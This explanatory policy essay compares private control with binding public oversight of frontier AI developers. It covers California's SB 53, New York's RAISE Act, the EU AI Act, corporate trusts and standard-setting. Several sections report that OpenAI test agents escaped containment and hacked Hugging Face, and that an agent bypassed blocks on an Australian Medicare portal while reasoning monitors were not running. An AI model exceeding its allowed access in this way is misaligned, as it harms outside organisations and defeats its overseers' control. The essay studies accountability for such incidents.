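# Private control or public accountability for frontier AI, and how multi-stakeholder standard-setting works

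## What private control, public accountability and technical standards are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make such models, as do a handful of Chinese companies. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later adjustments. The law places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

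Private control is the power of a company's owners and managers to decide on training, testing, release and access without outside approval. They choose how large a model to train, on which data and for which skills, and which tests to run under what conditions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so they could measure how well their models could hack. Companies also decide when to release a model and who can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been the responsible course but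 objects that one firm made the choice without public deliberation. Companies also decide most of what outsiders learn about these decisions.

SB 53 limits that last freedom. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model, but they don't need permission to train or release one.

### Accountability and a test for it

People use "accountability" for nearly anything they like in an institution, including openness, fairness and even polite service. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning that researchers can check against facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or supervisory agency. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the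 forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The definition separates accountability from transparency, consultation and control, which often go by the same name. Transparency is not enough, because a company can publish hundreds of pages without anyone being in a position to question it. Consultation takes place before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Control is broader than accountability, because a government can steer conduct with orders or subsidies and never ask for an explanation. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, since without it the actor merely provides information. The forum need not punish anyone itself, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it.

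In an earlier working paper, *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, Bovens gives two reasons for calling accountability public. The account is open to citizens, and it concerns matters in the public domain. He mainly had officials and public bodies in mind, but he extends the idea to private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public money. Frontier developers fit that extension unevenly. The better reason for including them is that their mistakes can harm people who never dealt with them, which makes their conduct a matter of public interest whoever paid for the model.

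For a frontier developer, the definition comes down to five questions:

1. Is there a body, acting for the public, to which the developer answers?
2. Must the developer explain its conduct to that body, or may it choose whether to?
3. Can the body demand more than the developer offers?
4. Can the body pass judgement on what the company and its managers did?
5. Can consequences follow that the developer has no power to refuse?

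This test is somewhat stricter than Bovens's, which accepts a self-imposed obligation, such as a voluntary audit, and counts bad publicity as a consequence. It is stricter because the dispute over frontier AI is largely about whether a company should be free to stop explaining itself when explaining works against its interests. A test that accepted voluntary accounts would settle that dispute by definition. How much the public gets to see is a separate question, and a matter of degree.

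### One break-in under three arrangements

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step.

OpenAI reported on the Hugging Face intrusion voluntarily, so it chose whether to explain, to whom, and which questions to allow. It summarised the event on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Arnold and Llerena note that outsiders still could not tell how hard the test environment had been to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether earlier incidents had given warning. OpenAI later let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, examine the incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they looked at 18 days in June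 and July, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. As a result, the public learned a good deal about the agents but rather little about OpenAI's management.

A statutory reporting duty removes the first of those choices, at least in principle. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met every part of that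 definition. A deputy director at the Office told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

Even a legally required report would have contained little detail. It must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain it through a records request. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor may see it, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. The law firm O'Melveny puts the civil penalty at up to $1 million per violation, enforced by the state attorney general. The penalty applies to violations of the statute, such as failing to report. A developer that reported promptly and had followed its own framework would face no SB 53 penalty for the break-in itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections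 in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports would have.

On the five questions, California's duty provides a public body and, for a narrow class of events, an obligation. It provides much less questioning and judgement, which is why Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have investigative powers. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation of the break-in, which could provide some of that questioning and judgement.

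If the state owned the developer, a minister could demand the complete logs the same afternoon and dismiss the managers without proving that they broke any law. No regulator has that much leverage. But Bovens describes democratic accountability as a chain running from officials to ministers, from ministers to parliament, and from parliament to voters. A minister who withheld the logs would break that chain, and might want to because they would now embarrass the government itself. Criminal prosecution could also be harder. Bovens reported in 2007 that most European countries gave all public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and that only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted the criminal liability of both central and local government. Whether a state-owned AI company would have such immunity would depend on its legal form.

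### Ownership, oversight and state control

Ownership determines who appoints a company's managers and takes its profits, while oversight determines who can question those managers and act on the answers. A privately owned company can still face strict oversight. A state can also own shares that bring in money but give it no right to question the managers. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes proposals for such shares: small non-voting stakes, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent, whose returns would go into a public fund. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent. Kalash notes that a stake could weaken oversight, since a state that profits from a company has a reason to go easy on it. He proposes keeping the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them.

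State control does not guarantee public accountability either. Stanger describes an executive order of June 2026 under which American developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency picks the models through a classified process, and the government does not intend to publish the implementing rules. In China, by her account, the Cyberspace Administration reviews models before their public release and negotiates the real terms with companies in private. She treats the two systems as closely related, which seems a little hasty because the American scheme is voluntary and gives officials information more than control. Still, officials in both countries can learn things about a model that citizens cannot, and citizens have no way to judge how officials use that information.

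A public body can also hold a company accountable without controlling it. For example, a court can question a company, judge it and order it to pay for harm it caused, without telling it what to train.

### From self-regulation to public ownership

Most proposals for governing frontier AI fall somewhere among four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
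|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company, or reviewers it picks | Whatever the company decides, plus bad publicity |
| Co-regulation | Private bodies, towards goals in a law | Private auditors or the company, under public supervision | Loss of approval, or action by the supervising authority |
| Binding law | Legislature or public agency | Public agency or court | Fines, orders, damages |
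| Public ownership | The state as owner | Board, ministry and any separate regulator | Dismissal of managers, loss of funding |

Under the five-question test, self-regulation is weak mostly because the company designs the checks on itself. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts, and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger thinks this should be expected when a company creates its own overseer, because the company also decides what the overseer may review.

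Real arrangements mix these types. SB 53 is a binding law, but it lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on the American securities industry's self-regulator. Stanger classes the plan as self-regulation, but it would be co-regulation in the sense used here if the law required models to pass the body's tests before release and a public agency supervised the body.

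Public ownership, the last option, fits awkwardly with the others because it changes who owns the company but does little to determine who writes the safety rules. A state-owned laboratory could regulate itself as freely as a private one.

### Technical standards and where they get their force

A law can require a model to be secure or accurate, and technical standards often specify what to measure, how to measure it and what result is good enough. Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) gives the usual international definition: a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard may specify a product, a test method, a vocabulary or a way of running an organisation.

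The recognised standards bodies are mostly private. ISO and IEC work internationally, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the three official European organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *European Guide on Standards and Regulation* (2015) outlines the procedure. Technical experts draft a text, the public can comment on it, and the interested parties who took part must reach consensus. Consensus means that no important interest still opposes the text on a point of substance and that the drafters have tried to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. The rule protects minorities from being overridden, but it also lets an industry delay a demanding clause it dislikes.

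A process is multi-stakeholder when companies, civil society, academics and sometimes governments take part in writing the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires standards bodies to encourage participation by small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. According to one of its recitals, this gives those groups no voting rights unless a body's own rules provide them. Even a vote would not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense, because it shapes the rule in advance and gives nobody the power to call a company to account afterwards.

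Capture occurs when rules or their enforcement are shaped to serve the regulated companies rather than the public. Standards committees are an obvious place to look for it, because companies employ many of the people who understand the technology and can pay them to attend meetings for years. Evidence of capture would be a rule or a pattern of enforcement that favours the companies at the public's expense, not just the presence of their employees on a committee. Regulators can also be captured, as can a government that holds shares in the companies.

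Standards are voluntary by default. The European Union's consolidated regulation (2024) defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards become binding through something outside the document, most directly a law. Legislators can make a standard mandatory by copying it into a statute. In Europe, they more often set essential requirements and let companies use a standard to show that they meet them. A company that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers. According to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider under the EU's AI Act may still ignore such a standard and work from its own reading of the law. SB 53 works less directly. It requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards into their frameworks, and to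 comply with those frameworks, so a standard that a company adopts there can become binding on that company.

A contract can also make a standard binding between two parties. A hospital or ministry that buys an AI system can write a standard into the purchase terms, and a supplier that departs from it is in breach. The CEN-CENELEC guide lists contracts and public procurement among the ordinary uses of standards, along with reducing liability risk. When someone sues a company over harm, a judge may have to decide whether it took reasonable care. A published standard is useful evidence of what careful companies do, but the judge can still find that following it was not enough.

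## The case for leaving frontier AI to the companies

Few people who want companies to keep control of frontier AI want those companies to be exempt from the law. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, explains this position most fully in the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes state ownership and licensing, and he rejects the premise that AI is "too important to be left to competitive markets and decentralized experimentation". But he accepts broad-based taxes and "generally applicable regulations". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took a similar position in October 2026 when it welcomed a voluntary accord between the White House and leading developers.

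In *Who should own AI?* (The Business Times, July 2026), Vikram Khanna makes a narrower case. Replying to two economists who wanted to nationalise parts of the industry, he opposes state ownership but wants mandatory testing, independent audits and compulsory incident reports. His arguments therefore count much more against a state-owned laboratory than against a regulator, as do many of Thierer's.

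### Knowledge and the pace of change

Thierer calls markets "a discovery process". Nobody knows beforehand which technical approaches will work. Rival companies find out by trying them, and most of the resulting expertise stays with the people who ran the trials. Officials choosing among approaches would know less and would tend to favour existing ones, because "bureaucracies excel at preserving existing structures and procedures". Thierer concludes that competing firms should keep making these choices.

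This argument is persuasive about which products to build, since a company that makes a poor product loses customers and learns from the loss. But a dangerous product can sell very well. OpenAI was also slow to read evidence it was close to. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company took a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning did not run on those tests.

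Cato's preferred arrangement would also leave some of the judging to an external auditor, whom the developer would choose to examine its controls. If an auditor can learn enough to do that, a public agency could presumably hire similar people, provided it paid them enough.

Cato also argues that capabilities change so quickly that a detailed rule written in advance may soon require the wrong precaution or block a better one. It prefers commitments that assign responsibilities and leave the methods open. But companies' own rules also become outdated. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the framework still specified no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had already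 put its model Astra in that class for cyber operations. OpenAI had announced an update the month before. The lesson is mostly about how to write rules, because a law that requires a current and adequate framework will become outdated more slowly than one that lists particular tests.

### Rivals, delay and diffusion

Thierer thinks several developers are safer than one controller, chiefly because people may come to rely on AI models for knowledge and opinion, and whoever controls the only model could then shape what they read. With "multiple models, competing perspectives, and diverse sources of knowledge," people could turn to another source. The argument applies to a private monopolist as well as to a government, although Thierer worries mainly about governments.

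It is uncertain how many rivals the market will support. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes an industry where a handful of firms increasingly control the chips and data, and customers complain of high switching costs. Competition also protects against censorship better than it protects against accidents. If any of five developers could release a model that helps someone attack a power grid, adding a sixth would increase the danger.

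One argument for leaving frontier AI to the companies is that people lose the benefits of a useful model while it waits for approval, and foreign competitors won't wait. Khanna grants that nationalising the leading laboratories might make AI safer, but expects the result to be "slower and less capable". In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*, Bret Swanson puts planned American investment over the next five years at more than $6 trillion. He says the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 nearly match the best American ones at lower cost. He argues that a cautious United States would lose the investment and the lead, and the dangerous capabilities would still arrive.

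Claims about China's position have been too vague to show how much harm a given delay would do. Thierer (2025) used the heading "China Has Caught Up" in testimony to Congress in April 2025. Fifteen months later, Swanson announced that China was "no longer nine months behind", so either the gap had reopened or it had never closed. The argument also depends on the length of the delay, and is much stronger against an open-ended licensing procedure than against a two-week test.

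Khanna argues that AI has spread too widely for governments to contain it as they do nuclear power, which they control because it can also produce weapons. "You cannot ring-fence what has already leaked into millions of laptops", Khanna writes. A government can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, but AI consists of code, trained models and know-how, which have already spread through universities, public repositories and freely downloadable Chinese models.

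He is right about models that anyone can download. His point mostly doesn't apply to the newest models of the leading American companies, because the companies keep them on their own servers and training their successors takes thousands of specialised chips. Khanna makes the same exception, saying that the nuclear comparison "actually holds some water" for the most capable models and that the state should "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown. Once a model has spread, a company can't recall downloaded copies any more than a government can, so its spread is as much an argument against private control as against public control.

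### Courts, customers and investors

Defenders of private control also argue that existing laws already apply to AI developers. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Thierer cites the view that laws on discrimination and data security apply to AI as they would to anything else. Cato expects the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, to punish companies that break public promises, and audit records to help courts tell negligence from honest accident. Customers can leave and investors can sell, so a careless developer should face consequences without a new regulator.

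Existing law has some force. AI Central, a commentary site, reports that the commission is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained and disclosed a series of incidents, and plans to compel executives to testify. By the five-question test, such an investigation is worth more than a voluntary report because a public body chooses the questions.

It also comes after the event, sometimes years later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Legal pressure eventually made Meta respond after investor pressure had failed.

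In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, explains why customers and investors may not protect the public. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over the harm a company does to them, but the general public has no contract and so cannot charge for harm. Only stockholders may elect, remove or sue directors, and Anthropic writes that the main accountability mechanisms in company law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Investors punish a careless company by selling its shares only if they expect the carelessness to cost them money.

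### Whether regulation protects the largest companies

Complying with regulation has fixed costs. A developer needs lawyers, security staff and people to run and document tests whether it has a hundred million users or none. A company with billions in revenue can afford this, while an entrant may give up. If the large companies also help draft the rules, they can make their existing practices the legal minimum for everyone, and regulation meant to restrain them would then protect them from competition.

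Thierer relies mainly on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn found the Board so thoroughly captured that he helped to abolish it. Swanson predicts "regulatory capture that cements one or two current leaders and blocks upstarts" in AI. AI Central sees the beginnings of this in the White House accord, because the signatories already have the safety teams and board committees it describes, and a similar law would make smaller developers pay to build them. Even Cato, which likes the accord, concedes that smaller firms took no part in negotiating it.

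The airline comparison applies only in part. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled prices and routes, whereas California's SB 53 does not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. An agency that receives safety reports has no duty to keep any developer in business, but a government that owned shares in the leading developers would have a reason to do so, as the trade association NetChoice warns.

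Size thresholds are the usual reply to the argument about costs. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, a start-up is exempt from the heaviest duties even if it trains a very large model. This answers most of the objection to requiring companies to publish a framework and follow it.

A size exemption answers less of this objection for open-weight developers, which publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Some of these developers, such as Nvidia, are far above any plausible revenue threshold. Open-weight developers of any size would also struggle to comply with a law that required them to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model, because they no longer control the copies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones. A size exemption does little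 to prevent this, so the duties themselves would have to be ones that a developer can meet before it publishes the model.

Regulation can also hurt a small developer by burdening its customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that use-based regulation, which governs what people do with AI, can be more onerous than rules for the models themselves, because compliance costs deter people from adopting AI. A start-up exempt from every developer duty still loses the sale if a hospital finds the paperwork too much. Exemption thresholds also don't help when officials act informally. James Pethokoukis, in *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, says that Washington's informal security reviews can delay a release with little explanation. He calls this dicey for a wealthy laboratory and impossible for an open-model start-up. His complaint is about the lack of clear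 procedure, which a statute with deadlines and published criteria might fix.

Exemptions can also weaken safety. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover that laboratory, but it would also put the full burden back on a new entrant, so legislators have to choose how much of each problem to accept.

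### Foundations, trusts and safety committees

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built internal structures that are supposed to make them serve more than their shareholders. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider society as well as profit. This legal form requires little by itself. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* notes that the board decides how to weigh the interests and which benefits and harms to report. Who can remove the directors matters more.

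| Office | Who fills it | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI company director | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic director, majority of seats | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic director, other seats | Shareholders, with founders casting 50.1 per cent of votes | Shareholders |
| Chief executive of either company | The company's board | The company's board |

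The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI's stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every company director and can replace them at any time. OpenAI claims in *Built to benefit everyone* to have "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The claim has some merit. Under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

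The weakness is that the two boards share most of their members. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation voted to dismiss the company's directors, nearly everyone voting would be deciding on their own seat. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company board. Paul Christiano's appointment appears to meet this condition, since the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company board, but the independent directors are still a small minority.

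By the five-question test, the Foundation has real powers over the company, which the company can't stop it from using. But the public doesn't choose the Foundation's directors and has no right to question them. The public bodies involved are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the terms of the arrangement. The company must publish an annual report on its mission, and Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes. This provides some public accountability for keeping the agreement, but very little for any particular decision to test or release a model.

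Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, joined the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do so.

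The founders keep a great deal of power alongside the Trust. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company controlled by the seven co-founders will cast 50.1 per cent of votes on general shareholder matters. Holders of ordinary shares, who include the founders as well as public investors, will cast the other 49.9 per cent. The Trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and governance committee.

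Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement, and so remove the Trust's powers, without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises over time. The designers wanted a way to correct the experiment if it went wrong. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If so, the people the Trust is meant to restrain can remove the restraint when they agree. The Trust therefore fails the fifth question, and it fails the first because nobody outside Anthropic and the Trust has a say in choosing trustees.

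Board safety committees are closer to day-to-day decisions about models. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of two of its directors, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release. Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Those are signs of a working check, but the committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract terms that define a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the committee can block. Their information about the two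 delays comes from Kolter's testimony in a private lawsuit.

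## The case for binding public oversight of private developers

Supporters of binding oversight think outsiders need a more dependable source of information than testimony in a private lawsuit. They would let developers stay privately owned, choose their products and keep their profits, but would have a public authority set limits, demand information and punish breaches.

### Risks to people who never agreed to them

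A developer that tests a dangerous model keeps any gains, but other people may bear the cost if the test causes harm. Economists call such a cost an externality. Suppose better containment costs $10 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of $5 billion in damage. It prevents $50 million in expected damage, so it is well worth the price. But a developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage would lose just $5 million on average without the containment, so it saves money by skipping it.

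Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar point when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had suggested to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the country's organisations invest more in website safeguards, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The advice was sensible, since criminals can use AI agents too, but it leaves potential victims to pay for their own protection.

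Courts can make developers pay for some of the harm they cause to outsiders, as defenders of private control expect. But a court can't collect more than a company has, and victims who never learn of a break-in won't sue. The externality argument doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, because outsiders also gain from useful models and lose when a rule delays one for little benefit.

Competition can make the problem worse. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Each company might accept the delay if the others did, but none wants to go first. A law that binds them all removes much of the risk of losing customers by being cautious, but it doesn't restrain rivals outside its jurisdiction. The argument is therefore stronger for national and international rules than for state ones.

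A voluntary pact among the companies could in principle do the same job as binding public oversight, but a company can leave a pact when leaving is most profitable. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI laws urged the leading developers in September to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, with outside verification. The legislators said they did not see it as a replacement for government action. They asked for it because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

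There is also a democratic argument for binding oversight, because a few unelected executives are deciding what risks millions of people will run. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, dismissed praise for OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face break-in. He said in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that he would celebrate the company "when they stop putting my life at risk". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined the Australian inquiry's request to hear from him and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

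Companies often make important decisions without a public vote. A drug company can develop a medicine without a mandate, but it needs a regulator's approval to sell it, because legislatures have decided what risks patients may face. The democratic argument supports limits of that kind, but it doesn't give officials any particular claim to choose what a developer trains. A law passed in California also gives Australians no more say than they had before.

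### Who knew about the break-ins

The 2026 incidents best support the argument that oversight is needed because regulators lack information that developers hold. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of records for other cases of its models doing things nobody intended. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using around 7,000 specialised chips, and had notified over 100 organisations. No regulator holds those records, and few could afford to search them.

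Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, sets out what OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack from 16 to 20 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers the public announcements. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* covers the delay between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation.

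| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detects and stops an attack but can't identify the attacker | |
| 16 July | OpenAI reads of the attack without connecting it to its own tests | Hugging Face tells the public and law enforcement; OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds an attack on its own software store and links it to its cyber tests | |
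| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials, which Hugging Face has already done |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish detailed reports |

For the August reports, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That is shorter than the 18 days Mission Local reported.

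The Australian case began earlier but became public later. An internal OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, bypassed blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public files, although OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes what OpenAI was publishing in the meantime.

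| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal; neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, which runs it, notices | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of old runs | |
| 10 September | | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | |
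| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | Services Australia tells the national signals intelligence agency |
| 16 September | | OpenAI publishes six other incidents and a new reporting framework, apparently without mentioning this one |
| 17 September | | Services Australia briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach | The minister's office tells the prime minister's office |
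| Late September | | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI was slow in both cases. In July it failed to notice what its agents were doing. In August it knew about the Medicare breach but waited at least four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts, and conceded that it should have given partial information sooner. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

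Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that several AI companies, not just OpenAI, disclosed break-outs weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

### What a reporting duty would have changed

If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. New York's forthcoming 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the roughly eight weeks OpenAI took to find the breach, because both reporting periods start only after the event, and California's starts at discovery.

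The California duty probably wouldn't have applied. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Nothing on that scale happened in Australia. The law's deception clause covers a model that deceives its own developer, but the controls this agent got around belonged, as far as is known, to the portal.

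Even a qualifying report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. A useful duty for cases like these would cover unauthorised access to other people's systems, even if no one had yet suffered serious harm, and would require the developer to warn the victim directly.

Another weakness of a deadline that runs from discovery is that it never starts if a company doesn't search its records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a large review that SB 53 did not expressly require. To close this gap, the law would need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

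Better reporting by the developer wouldn't guarantee that citizens found out about a breach. On 18 September, the minister's office asked Services Australia whether OpenAI might disclose the breach. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A government may have good reason to close a security hole before announcing it, but it may also want time to prepare its own defence. SB 53 gives the public only an annual summary of anonymised, combined incidents from 2027.

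### How the main laws work

Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. But it gives the Office no express power to demand a company's records.

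New York's RAISE Act is closer to ordinary financial supervision. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Privately or closely held companies must give details of their owners, and large developers fund the office through a shared charge. The incident reports contain little more than California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four basic items and notes that private individuals can't sue under the Act. The new office's rules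 could therefore matter more than the shorter deadline.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor can examine records that a company does not publish, and can do so before an accident happens. Whether this makes companies accountable to the public depends on who appoints the auditor and whether a public body can act on the findings.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the four. The European Parliament's *AI Act* shows that the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with no fines for providers in the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change that start date.

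Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from a provider, test the model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must assess that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay. The law presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show compliance, but following it doesn't remove the Commission's powers.

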